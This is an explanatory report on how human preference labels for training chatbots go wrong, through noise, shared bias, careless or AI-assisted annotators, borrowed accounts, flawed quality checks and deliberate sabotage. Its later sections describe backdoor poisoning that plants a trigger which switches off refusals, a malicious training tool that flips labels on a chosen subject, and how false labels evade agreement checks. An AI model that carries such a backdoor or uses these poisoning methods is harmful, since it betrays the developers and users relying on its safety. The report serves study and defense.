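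To find out whether this matters for the final verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much an annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected if the same annotator's ratings were grouped at random. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how the annotator rates.

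The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. To get a majority verdict on whether each prompt was harmful, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they report 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent annotators voted, and 11 when only the less consistent ones did. The verdict on prompts near the threshold evidently depends on who votes, which is worrying when most training comparisons get a single label.

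In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis, the 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves, although they describe them in the abstract as the shift that filtering causes. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

The ratio compares ratings of *different* prompts on one theme, so a person who gives 100 to everything about weapons will look very consistent, even if some of those prompts deserve 60. Strict annotators may therefore score well without holding firmer views. Ghafouri and colleagues divide by each person's variability, which corrects for some of this. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

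Their finding about screening seems more secure. Characteristics such as age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, and the theme explained more of the variation than the annotator did, so developers can't avoid the problem by hiring different kinds of people.

### Random errors shrink a preference, shared errors move it

How much all this harms a model depends on whether the errors point in the same direction. Suppose that 80% of people truly prefer answer A to answer B, and that each label has a 20% chance of coming out reversed for reasons unrelated to the answers. A then wins

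0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of the recorded comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two rewards is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from log(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 to log(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75. A still ranks above B. In general, if a share e of labels flips at random, the winner's lead over 50% shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, and the order survives as long as e is below one half.

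Noise at this level may hardly change the policy. In the earlier two-answer example, with β at 0.25, the policy would give A 95% of the time instead of 99.6%. But the developer would need nearly four times as many labels to be equally sure that A is ahead. The noise distorts strong preferences most. Even if everybody thought B was dangerous, B would win 20% of the recorded comparisons, and the reward model would learn a gap of 1.39, the same as if people had really split four to one. The noise also makes deliberately false labels harder to detect.

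Wu tested the effect of randomly flipping labels on two reward models trained on Anthropic's public data. The average reward gap halved when 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. (The arithmetic above would put the halfway point at 22% for an 80% preference.) Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips, as one would expect if the flips leave the order of the answers intact. A developer who watched only accuracy would probably miss the damage. The smaller model also relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39 when half the labels were flipped, at which point the labels carried no information.

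Honest errors, however, fall mostly on close comparisons, where Wu found that reversed labels do far more damage. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. These results overstate the effect of honest confusion, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, and people who are guessing would get about half of them right.

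Shared bias can do more damage than random error, even when it affects fewer labels. Suppose 60% of people would, on reflection, prefer a short answer to a long one. If a quarter of all labels flip at random, the short answer still wins 55% of the time. If instead a quarter of the people who would have chosen the short answer pick the long one because its length impresses them, the short answer wins only 45% of the time. The long answer now wins, although only 15% of labels are wrong, compared with 25% in the random case. Collecting more labels would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

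Both patterns appear in the PluriHarms test of wording. For one pair of prompts, about security research, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but some raised it and others lowered it, so the average moved by only 1.1 points. For the nuclear reactor pair, 24% changed their rating by that much, and the average moved by 14.9 points. Adding more annotators would have fixed the first problem but not the second. High agreement doesn't rule out shared bias either, because people with the same bias agree with each other. The language models that *TaP* used as annotators agreed with one another over 90% of the time, which could come from shared habits as easily as from better judgement.

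Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that annotators' state while they work could be a source of shared bias. They suggest that people under sustained stress, for instance from reading about abuse or suicide, may come to prefer answers that comfort the user at once and put off practical advice. If a share f of labels comes from people in this state, and it raises their probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the reward gap becomes 0.12. With β at 0.25 and the same two-answer policy as before, the model gives the comforting answer 62% of the time.

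Shared working conditions could also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. In another of their examples, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and opinions within each group have a correlation of 0.1. The 1,000 annotators then provide about as much statistical information as 48 independent people. The smaller effective sample makes the bias harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

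All these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but they have collected no data. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mostly from content moderators, who look at disturbing material all day, and there is little on people who compare chatbot answers. The pilot would look for the predicted style in answers from Tulu 3, an open language model, at three successive stages of training. It would only check whether the style can be measured reliably, and couldn't show that stressed annotators had caused it. The most direct prediction is that the more distressing material annotators have seen, the more they prefer comforting answers. Testing that would require individual annotators' records over time, which the companies that collect the labels don't share.

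## What does the work reward, and how do annotators cut corners?

The errors described so far come mostly from people who are trying to give good labels. Careful labeling takes time, but the developer can't tell from a label whether the annotator thought for two minutes or clicked carelessly.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, pays another, the agent, for effort that the principal can't observe. Effort is a burden on the agent, who may therefore put in less than the principal paid for. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to preference labels. In its model, an annotator considers each comparison properly with probability η and otherwise chooses at random. The developer wants η to be close to 1 but sees only the choices.

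Employers can catch mistakes in photograph labels by inspecting them, since labeling a cat as a dog is wrong. Inspection works badly for preference labels, because an annotator who picks a blunt answer over a warm one may have thought hard about the choice. Nobody can trace a fault in the finished model back to one annotator's carelessness either, because developers pool each annotator's labels with everyone else's, and often with AI feedback.

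### What fast guessing pays

Suppose a platform pays 50 cents per comparison. Reading both answers properly takes two minutes, so a careful annotator earns $15 an hour. Clicking at random takes 20 seconds, which pays $90 an hour. (These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever guessing is much quicker than reading.)

A time limit can push even a conscientious person in the same direction. If the platform allows 90 seconds per comparison and pays nothing for late work, an annotator who needs two minutes can only earn money by skimming. The communications specialist in bianet's *Humans in the machine* was in a similar position when the client cut the time for each task and she lost her pay for any task that ran over. Dias reports that, according to the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations, technology companies can influence working conditions by cutting costs and demanding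 tight deadlines, even without employing anyone directly.

Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush, and Anthropic thought it encouraged better conversations. But it doesn't reward careful reading, because annotators who click inattentively earn the same as those who think about their choices.

Checks reduce what guessers earn, but guessing can still pay better than careful work. Suppose the platform hides 20 golden questions in a batch of 200 comparisons, and a careful annotator gets each of them right 95% of the time. The platform pays $60 for the batch regardless of accuracy, plus a $40 bonus to anyone who gets at least 16 golden questions right. Careful annotators earn the bonus 99.7% of the time and guessers 0.6%. But the guesser still collects about $60 for 67 minutes' work, or $54 an hour, while the careful annotator earns about $15 an hour. Careful work pays better only if the bonus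 makes up more than about $84 of the $100 total.

So catching guessers deters them only if they lose more than their time was worth. Vendors can impose a larger penalty by dismissing people, which deprives them of all future work, but this threat is weak if the work may disappear anyway. A Mercor worker called Katya in 凤凰网's Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) joined a project that stopped without warning two days later, and a supervisor then announced that it was over. Mercor's next offer, to rate chatbot conversations, reached her on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes after she signed. Having just lost one job overnight, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. The insecurity gave her a reason to do as much work as possible while it lasted, but not necessarily to do it well.

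### Handing the work to a chatbot

Annotators can also save time by giving the task to a chatbot. The best measurements of this are from 2023 and cover summaries, not comparisons. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to condense abstracts from a medical journal into about 100 words. They paid $1 per summary, which they estimated at $15 an hour, and received 46 distinct summaries from 44 workers.

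To estimate how many of these came from a language model, the researchers trained a classifier on 128 summaries that people had written for an earlier study, the original abstracts, and 320 summaries by ChatGPT. It was right 99% of the time on held-out examples, and 97% of the time on examples from abstracts it hadn't seen. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, had detected only 6 of 10 ChatGPT summaries. The classifier put the probability of AI authorship above 50% for 21 of the 46 new summaries, and above 98% for 15 of them. The published range of 33% to 46% comes from these two thresholds. The statistical uncertainty is wider, from 20% at the bottom of one confidence interval to 61% at the top of the other.

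Records of the workers' keystrokes support the estimate. Five workers typed their whole summary, and the classifier labeled all five summaries as human-written. Pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use, since workers often copied phrases from the abstract. But of the 13 pasted summaries that shared less than 10% of their text with the abstract, the classifier labeled 10 as AI-generated.

A larger follow-up gave similar results. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) set the same task for 168 workers on Prolific, a platform used mainly for research, and estimated that about a third had used a language model. They then divided another 720 workers among nine versions of the task to test ways of discouraging this. With no restrictions, the estimate was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when the instructions directly asked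 workers not to use language models and the abstract appeared as an image to prevent copying. Disabling copy and paste worked about as well as the image. Asking workers to use their own words had no clear effect.

These measures had drawbacks. Directly asking workers not to use AI made the human summaries slightly worse, in that they kept fewer of the abstract's important keywords. Blocking copy and paste removed one of the best clues that someone had used a chatbot, and asking workers afterwards was not a reliable substitute. Strict tests had identified 31 workers who finished impossibly fast or pasted in parts of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted using it. The image trick is also less effective now that chatbots can read images.

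The summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept more of the keywords than the human ones, 40% against 31%, but they were also much more alike, which is a problem for developers. A company that pays for human preference labels and unknowingly gets AI feedback also overpays, because it could get a model's opinion directly for much less money.

Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for a model, so these estimates don't show that a third of preference labels come from chatbots. When the task is to compare two answers, pasting them and the prompt into a chatbot takes longer than clicking at random, so someone who only wants to save time has less reason to do it. But pasting is still quicker than careful reading and likely to beat random clicking on golden questions, so stricter checks could turn some guessers into chatbot users. The method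 behind these estimates also wouldn't detect them, because a click contains no text for a classifier to examine.

However, much of today's expert work involves writing rather than just clicking. On Katya's first project, people wrote prompts, ideal answers and long lists of criteria, and contractors on Project Lily write critiques of ChatGPT's answers. Written work is easier to inspect, but it is also the work people most want to give to a chatbot.

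Cox found in September 2026 that vendors had fired several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI. One contractor, who admitted it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, said they "just needed a little boost". The letter referred to problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another contractor told Cox that AI use was common and almost the only thing that would get someone removed immediately. Mercor, which had hired two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it. It had also required Katya to install monitoring software on her computer.

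These accounts come from a handful of anonymous people, so they show that the practice exists but not how common it is. Dismissals don't show how much AI-written work gets through, either. Reviewers work largely by eye. According to Cox, they look for repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously quick work, and the guidelines forbid them to use detection software because it is unreliable. They are told to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, which should protect some honest people who use a lot of dashes. But most of these clues are in the writing, so if a contractor only picks an answer, speed is almost the only clue left, and contractors can hide it by waiting before they click.

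### Spam and borrowed accounts

Cutting corners can also become a business. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an *Inc.* magazine investigation into Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. The programme was meant to employ experts, but internal documents describe a lot of spam, defined as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid because there were too few people to catch them, and that some came back after Scale removed them by disguising their location. A former manager said nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees clients required, and remembered receiving 800 spammers at once.

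Scale told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had clear safeguards to remove spam before delivery to customers. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the documents describe what contributors submitted, while Scale's defence concerns what it delivered. It isn't clear whether Scale caught enough of the spam, and its methods don't inspire confidence. Supervisors were advised to use ZeroGPT, the kind of automatic detector that OpenAI now forbids in its guidelines, and staff were instructed in memos to refuse or remove contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such bans exclude honest workers and give dishonest ones a reason to fake their location.

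Outlier, Scale's platform for training chatbots, pays different rates in different countries, so an account registered in Europe or North America is valuable to someone in Kenya or India. Briefly's *AI training is booming* cites a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts for this sort of work. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters asked about them.

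For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters posed sometimes as account holders and once as a buyer. One man offered to open an Outlier account with a reporter's Spanish phone number and identity documents, and claimed to get ten accounts a day ready for work. A reporter posing as a Romanian account holder advertised 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the tasks. Six Kenyans discussed the job, and one said a Canadian account holder already gave him 50%. Some of the trade is fraud. One seller took $100 for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour, demanded another $50, and never handed over the account.

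AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier didn't answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. There is some evidence that it does investigate them, as one man who ran a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

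A borrowed account doesn't necessarily produce bad labels. One of the Kenyan workers, who claimed skills in mathematics, chemistry and biology, said he had to submit good work to keep an account because Outlier suspends people for poor work. But the developer no longer knows whose judgement it has bought. If it wants evidence of what Spaniards prefer, it can't use even a careful label from Nairobi. Borrowed accounts also weaken the threat of dismissal. The account in the failed sale was first advertised at $70, or two hours' pay at the rate the seller claimed. If real accounts cost about that much, someone who earns several times the normal hourly rate by guessing can easily afford to replace one.

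### Checking without an answer key

A vendor could have an expert label some of the same comparisons and see how often the annotator agrees. Liu and colleagues show why this takes so many checks. In their model, the chance of agreement is

(1 + c × η) / 2

where c measures how strongly careful annotators and experts tend to favour the same answers. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If those workers were always careful, c was about 0.26. An annotator who guessed on a fifth of comparisons would then agree with the expert 60% of the time. Out of 100 checked labels, that's 60 matches instead of 63, while chance alone commonly moves the count by about five in either direction.

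Liu and colleagues calculated the best that any such test could do on four preference datasets, even if the tester knew what share of people preferred each answer. On three of them, reducing the errors to a reasonable level would still take 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert might have to repeat several hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company with that many expert hours could have the experts do the labelling, but would then need a way to check the experts.

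They prefer to show the annotator some comparisons twice. This avoids the problem of differing tastes, because someone who likes blunt answers should like them both times. If careful annotators repeat their choice 95% of the time, someone who guesses on a fifth of comparisons will repeat theirs 86% of the time. That gap is much easier to detect than the one between 63% and 60%.

The 95% is optimistic, though. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choices only 68% of the time after three days. If careful annotators are only that consistent, an occasional guesser would score 64%, which removes most of the gap between them. The test also relies on careless people choosing at random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will repeat every choice without reading either answer.

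### Golden questions and bonuses

Golden questions avoid some of this trouble because the company already knows the answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), from much the same team, works out how an annotator would respond to a bonus for passing such a test and what the questions should look like.

Their main point is that people adjust to the test. In the earlier batch of 200 comparisons, with $90 of the $100 held back as a bonus, guessing on every comparison no longer pays for an annotator whose time is worth $15 an hour, but guessing on one in ten does. It lowers the chance of the bonus from 99.7% to 96.4%, which costs $3 on average, but saves 33 minutes, which are worth more than $8. This annotator does best by guessing on about one comparison in seven, and will sometimes miss a bonus through bad luck.

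If annotators never adjusted, extra golden questions would make such bad luck vanish at an exponential rate. But a more precise test also tells annotators more exactly how much effort they need to pass, so they can work closer to the pass mark. The company can correct for this by raising the pass mark, but people then still miss the bonus fairly often. Liu and colleagues prove that, with n golden questions, the loss to the company shrinks only in proportion to

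1 / √(n × log n)

Increasing the number of questions from 25 to 100 would cut the loss by about 58%. The loss arises because annotators in the model dislike risk, so a company has to pay them more when a careful person can fail by accident.

In theory, paying a little for each correct golden question works better than paying one bonus for passing. *How Humans Help LLMs* shows that the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many questions would cut it by 75%, and that no other contract can improve on this rate. But paying per correct answer gives the company less control over how much effort people choose, whereas a pass mark keeps effort close to a set level. Both results give the rate at which the loss falls but not its size. They also assume that the company knows how much annotators dislike effort and that each annotator is equally careful on every comparison.

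Liu, Cai and colleagues draw two criteria for good golden questions from the theory. The answer should be nearly certain, since a comparison that splits careful people evenly can't expose a guesser. The questions should also look like the ordinary work, or people will concentrate on the golden questions and guess on the rest. They suggest shortlisting the comparisons where an existing reward model predicts the winner with the most confidence, then having experts make the final selection. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's predictions for the most confident tenth of comparisons matched the existing labels over 90% of the time.

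They tested the second criterion on 90 Prolific workers, who each judged which of two answers was safer for nine prompts. Two of the nine were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus of half the base pay. The golden questions looked like any others for 45 of the workers, while the other 45 saw the same questions with an added instruction to choose a particular answer, a common attention check in surveys.

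| Golden questions | Accuracy on other questions, if passed | Accuracy on other questions, if failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look like ordinary comparisons | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contain an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated good annotators from bad ones more sharply, as predicted, but the evidence is modest. The groups were small, and with only two golden questions, someone guessing at random would pass a quarter of the time. Everyone was offered a bonus, so the experiment can't show that bonuses make people more careful. The seven other questions also had fairly clear answers, because the researchers needed a way to score them, while most real comparisons are closer.

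That points to a weakness in the criteria themselves, because people can often judge a comparison at a glance when its answer is nearly certain. Someone who skims every pair, picks the obvious winners and guesses on the rest could pass nearly every golden question. Their guesses would fall on the close comparisons, which developers most need people to think about. Golden questions therefore seem good at catching annotators who don't read at all, but poor at catching those who read without thinking. They can also catch some mechanical habits. For example, a golden question whose better answer is the shorter one will expose an annotator who always picks the longer.

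They must also stay secret. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes how Scale ran projects for major clients in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, including at least seven of Google's confidential instruction manuals. A vendor that handled its golden questions in the same way would soon be testing who had found the document. (A determined attacker poses a different problem, because they can answer the golden questions honestly and lie elsewhere.)

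### Paying people to agree

Peer prediction pays annotators according to how their answers relate to other people's, so it needs no answer key. Liu and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues (2005) and Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) among the sources of such schemes. The simplest version pays for every match with another annotator. In OpenAI's early projects, two careful people typically agreed about 73% of the time. Someone who guesses at random matches anyone else 50% of the time, so careful work earns more. But if everyone always picks the first answer, they all match every time and earn the maximum.

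Dasgupta and Ghosh propose subtracting the agreement one would expect anyway. The platform measures how often two people match on the same comparison, then subtracts how often their choices match on different comparisons. If the platform shows the answers in random order, careful annotators score 73 − 50 = 23 points. Guessers score 50 − 50 = 0, and people who always pick the first answer score 100 − 100 = 0.

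This scheme still rewards a shortcut if the shortcut depends on the answers themselves. If all annotators pick the longer answer, their choices match every time on shared comparisons but only half the time on different comparisons, so they score 50 points. The scheme would pay them more than twice as much for judging length as for judging quality.

It can also punish honest people with unusual tastes. When 73 people in a hundred prefer the warm reply, someone who honestly picks the blunt one matches a random colleague 27% of the time, for a score of −23. They could score 23 by pretending to prefer the warm reply. A developer might accept this if it wants annotators to copy its own taste and the crowd shares that taste. But if it wants to know what different people prefer, it would be paying some of them to hide their preferences. Liu and colleagues doubt that methods of this kind suit preference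 labels at all, because people can legitimately disagree.

Any such scheme needs at least two people to label some of the same comparisons, which costs money that the early projects preferred to spend on labeling new comparisons. It could also give annotators more reason to use chatbots. The language models in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Annotators who secretly relied on models like those would score about 40 points, compared with 23 for people who did the reading themselves.

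## Who could insert false labels, and has anyone done it?

Bonuses and peer prediction are designed for annotators who want to earn money with as little effort as possible. To pick the worse answer reliably, a saboteur has to read both answers and judge them properly, which takes as long as honest work and pays no better. A company can discourage guessing by making it unprofitable, but this won't discourage sabotage, which already brings in no extra money.

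The simplest sabotage is label flipping, or marking the worse answer as the better one. Flipping every label would be easy to notice, just as OpenAI's researchers noticed their accidentally reversed reward. To go undetected, an attacker has to flip labels selectively, for instance on only one subject. An attacker could also try to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

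### What each attacker controls

| Attacker | Prompts | Answers | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | Writes them on some projects | No control | Their own |
| A group, or one person with many accounts | Writes them on some projects | No control | A larger share, including some of the second opinions |
| Vendor or crowdsourcing platform | Sees them and could alter them | Sees them and could alter them | Everything it delivers |
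| Training software | Reads them and could alter them | Reads them and could alter them | Everything the developer feeds in |
| Publisher of a dataset | Chooses them all | Chooses or writes them all | Chooses them all |

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an attack that one dishonest annotator could attempt. The annotator writes harmful prompts that contain a trigger and labels the more harmful of the two answers as the better one. The goal is to train a model that behaves safely until someone types the trigger, and then complies with any request. The annotator can't write the answers or intervene when the reward model later scores the policy's output. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by editing Anthropic's public dataset, without placing anyone in a real workforce.

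They found that the attacker needed about 5% of the data for the backdoor to survive all of training, and thought this might be impractical. Whether it is depends on how the developer divides the work. If 10,000 contractors share a project equally, the attacker would need 500 of them to supply 5% of the labels. But Anthropic's 20 or so busiest workers in 2022 each produced about 4% of the data, so two of them could have reached 5% together if they did a typical share of the safety work.

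Annotators who coordinate can have more influence than they would separately. If a group holds a tenth of the accounts and the platform asks three randomly chosen annotators about each comparison, the group can outvote honest annotators on 2.8% of comparisons. Its members could also influence the review of labels, since some vendors use contractors to check other contractors' work. One person with many accounts has the same advantages and doesn't have to trust any accomplices. The man who told AlgorithmWatch about his multiple accounts said that Outlier had blocked 40 of them. That many accounts would make up only 0.4% of a 10,000-person project, but they could dominate a project for a few dozen specialists.

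Vendors have far more access, because every label passes through them. If someone at a vendor changed labels after the quality checks, those checks would not catch it. Management would risk the whole business by doing this, so a rogue employee or an intruder seems more plausible.

A person who publishes a preference dataset needs no access to anyone's workforce. Even large companies are exposed to false labels in public datasets, since Amazon built Rufus-Air from public data. Publishers also control the text of the answers, which allows attacks that annotators can't carry out. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which researchers added comparisons that taught the reward model to favour texts containing a chosen keyword. The trained model then expressed the attacker's preferred sentiment whenever a prompt mentioned that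 keyword. But the publisher can't choose who downloads the data or what other data a developer mixes with it, and anyone can inspect it while it is online.

### When the platform flips the labels

Entezami and Naseh's own experiment concerns an attack through a "platform", by which they mean the software that developers use for RLHF, not a company that supplies annotators. The attacker either writes a malicious tool of this kind or tampers with an existing one. Such tools are popular; TRL, an open-source library, had over 8 million downloads by January 2025.

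When a developer loads a preference dataset, the tool uses a classifier, a small model that recognises texts on the attacker's chosen subject, to find comparisons on that subject. It swaps the chosen and rejected answers in some or all of them, then trains the reward model and the policy as usual. Developers working on other subjects get normal results, so the tool seems trustworthy. Even honest and careful annotators can't prevent the swap, because it happens after they have finished.

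In the test, a developer wanted to reduce hate speech and the tool worked against that goal. Entezami and Naseh took 6,192 comparisons from Anthropic's public data, and their classifier found hate speech in a quarter of them. Flipping the labels on all of that quarter lowered one small reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 65.7% to 59.1%, and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. A developer with no clean run to compare might not find 59% suspicious, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

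The attacked reward models also gave higher scores to texts about the targeted groups, which Entezami and Naseh take as a sign that these models encourage hate speech. This is weak evidence because only the gaps between scores matter in the Bradley-Terry model, so one reward model can score everything higher than another and still prefer the same answers.

Their test of the full pipeline is more convincing, because a single clean reward model scored the answers of every trained policy. Those scores changed noticeably even when the tool flipped only a quarter of the targeted comparisons, or about 6% of the dataset. They tended to fall, though the largest of the three policies followed a slightly different pattern. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters. Entezami and Naseh acknowledge that a large human evaluation would be more reliable than a reward model's scores.

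A dishonest vendor could use the same method and would be harder to catch, because developers can't inspect what happens to labels inside another company. They can read the code of an open-source tool, although Entezami and Naseh doubt that most users could judge whether it is safe.

### Ways in

An attacker who wants to poison the data on a particular subject needs comparisons about it to label. These are easy to get when annotators choose the subject themselves, as they did for Anthropic in 2022. Casper and colleagues identify this freedom as an opening for malicious annotators. In 2023 they thought it was unclear how feasible such attacks were, but they classed the problem as one that better methods could solve without abandoning RLHF. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. They say Anthropic hadn't explored this because it already got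 good results with one person doing both.

Developers deliberately include harmful prompts in safety data to teach the model to refuse them, so a request for help with a murder doesn't stand out. As Rando and Tramèr point out, a developer can't find the poisoned examples by searching for harmful prompts or answers. Many projects also collect only one label per comparison, so there are no other labels to outvote a false one.

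Remote hiring makes it hard to know who is doing the work. *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle* (Ukoh, 2026) describes Nigerian annotators who bypassed Outlier's location restrictions for months to earn dollars. Then TikTok creators published videos showing how to do it, thousands of new accounts appeared, and Outlier froze both the new accounts and those of the earlier annotators. There is no sign that any of these annotators, who wanted the income, gave false labels. But if Ukoh is right that the surge exposed them, a few attackers who kept the method to themselves might have lasted much longer.

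Outlier's checks have since become stricter. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that workers' access to paid tasks can depend on identity checks and screen monitoring, and that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in European countries in October 2026 over the data Outlier collects about workers. Scale AI rejected the allegations, and regulators haven't established any wrongdoing. These checks should make it harder to run 40 accounts, but they do little about an annotator who signs up under their own name and intends to lie.

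Long subcontracting chains increase the number of people who could interfere, and they make false labels harder to trace. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* names one company in such a chain, Crossing Hurdles, which has recruited for Project Lily. An annotator who rents out an account adds another link that appears in no contract, which AlgorithmWatch calls "chain lengthening". When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether criminal networks might be behind some of these workers, Outlier gave no direct answer.

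Developers may also need to know who owns their suppliers, because a government that wanted to influence a model might find it easier to pressure a supplier than to infiltrate the developer. Dias lists Toloka among the data-work companies that Amazon uses, and GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes Toloka as formerly Russian-owned. This isn't evidence that anyone has tampered with Toloka's data.

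The industry's secrecy also hinders attackers. Annotators often know a project only by a nickname, so someone who wants to harm a particular company may not know whether they are working on its model.

### How honest disagreement hides false labels

Suppose that honest annotators agree with each other 73% of the time, as they did in OpenAI's early projects, and that one annotator flips a tenth of their labels at random. A flipped label matches a colleague's only when the two would honestly have disagreed, so this annotator's agreement rate is

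0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 68.4%

The gap is 4.6 percentage points. To notice it, the developer needs comparisons that a second person has also labelled. With n of these, the standard error of an honest annotator's agreement rate (roughly, how far chance usually moves it) is

√(0.73 × 0.27 / n)

Two standard errors equal 4.6 points when the developer can check about 370 of an annotator's items. Ziegler and colleagues gave only 5% of items to more than one person. At that rate, an annotator would have to label about 7,400 items before the developer had 370 to check.

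Even then, the test would miss the annotator half the time, because their expected score is exactly at the cut-off. It would also flag about 2% of honest annotators by chance, which is more than 200 people on a 10,000-person project. The number would be higher in practice, because some honest annotators have unusual tastes and agree with their colleagues less often.

Nor does a low score show malice. An annotator who guesses on a fifth of comparisons and labels the rest honestly has an agreement rate of

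0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 68.4%

This figure is the same as the saboteur's. Careless annotators are presumably much more common than saboteurs, so a vendor that saw this figure would probably assume carelessness. The vendor might well dismiss the annotator anyway, but it would have no particular reason to look for a pattern in the labels already delivered.

Lying about one subject is much harder to detect unless the developer checks agreement by subject. If a subject makes up 1% of an annotator's work and they flip every label on it, their overall agreement rate falls only to 72.5%, and the developer would need about 37,000 double-rated items to detect the drop at two standard errors. On that subject alone, their agreement rate would be 27%, and a handful of double-rated items would be enough to raise suspicion.

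Rando and Tramèr suspect that RLHF withstood smaller amounts of poisoned data because it must already tolerate frequent disagreement among annotators. They didn't test this explanation, and any such protection should be weaker if the false labels all push in the same direction.

### Why anyone would bother

Some annotators have good reason to resent their work. SOMO, the Dutch research centre that mapped the vendor market, cites September 2025 media reports that workers at GlobalLogic who helped improve Google's Gemini were fired after complaining about pay and conditions. In January 2026, workers went on strike at the Dublin offices of Covalen, whose services for Meta include AI training.

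Others fear that they are training their own replacement. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter, writes in Longreads (2026) that she turned to AI training when television work became scarce. Between February and April 2026, four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects, and the systems she helped to build could further damage her screenwriting career. Fowler doesn't claim to have sabotaged anything, and there is no sign that the strikers or the dismissed workers did. These accounts show only that people with a possible motive have access to the data.

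Outsiders could have more specific aims, such as bias against particular brands or topics, which Entezami and Naseh mention as a possible result of tampering. A company might want a chatbot to recommend its products, a government might want it to describe a war more favorably, and a criminal might want a trigger that switches off its refusals. These motives are plausible but hypothetical. A company can instead publish flattering web pages for the model to find, and a criminal can look for a prompt that gets past a finished model's refusals. Poisoning preference labels is slower than either, and the attacker can't be sure that the labels will be used or have any effect.

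### What is on record

The clearest account of sabotage comes from a contractor who had helped train models for several AI companies and spoke to 404 Media in September 2026. The contractor said they sometimes chose the worst answers to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. They were unsure how much difference this made, since hundreds of other people were also rating answers, but said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse", a remark that IBTimes Australia also reports.

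This is one anonymous person's account. It doesn't identify a damaged model, and nobody has measured the effect. The contractor describes general sabotage, with no chosen subject or trigger, which is the easiest kind to detect. If they picked the worst answer half the time and guessed otherwise, they would have agreed with honest colleagues on about 39% of comparisons, and fewer than ten items that a second person also rated would normally have been enough to expose them. If they kept such jobs for long, they either sabotaged less than this or worked for vendors that hardly checked.

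Vendors' security failures are better documented, though none is known to have led to false labels. Scale AI left client documents open to anyone with the link, and outsiders could edit some of them, according to TechRepublic. If the editable files included instructions for annotators, an outsider could have influenced a whole project by changing one sentence. The annotators would have given misleading labels in good faith and agreed with one another as usual.

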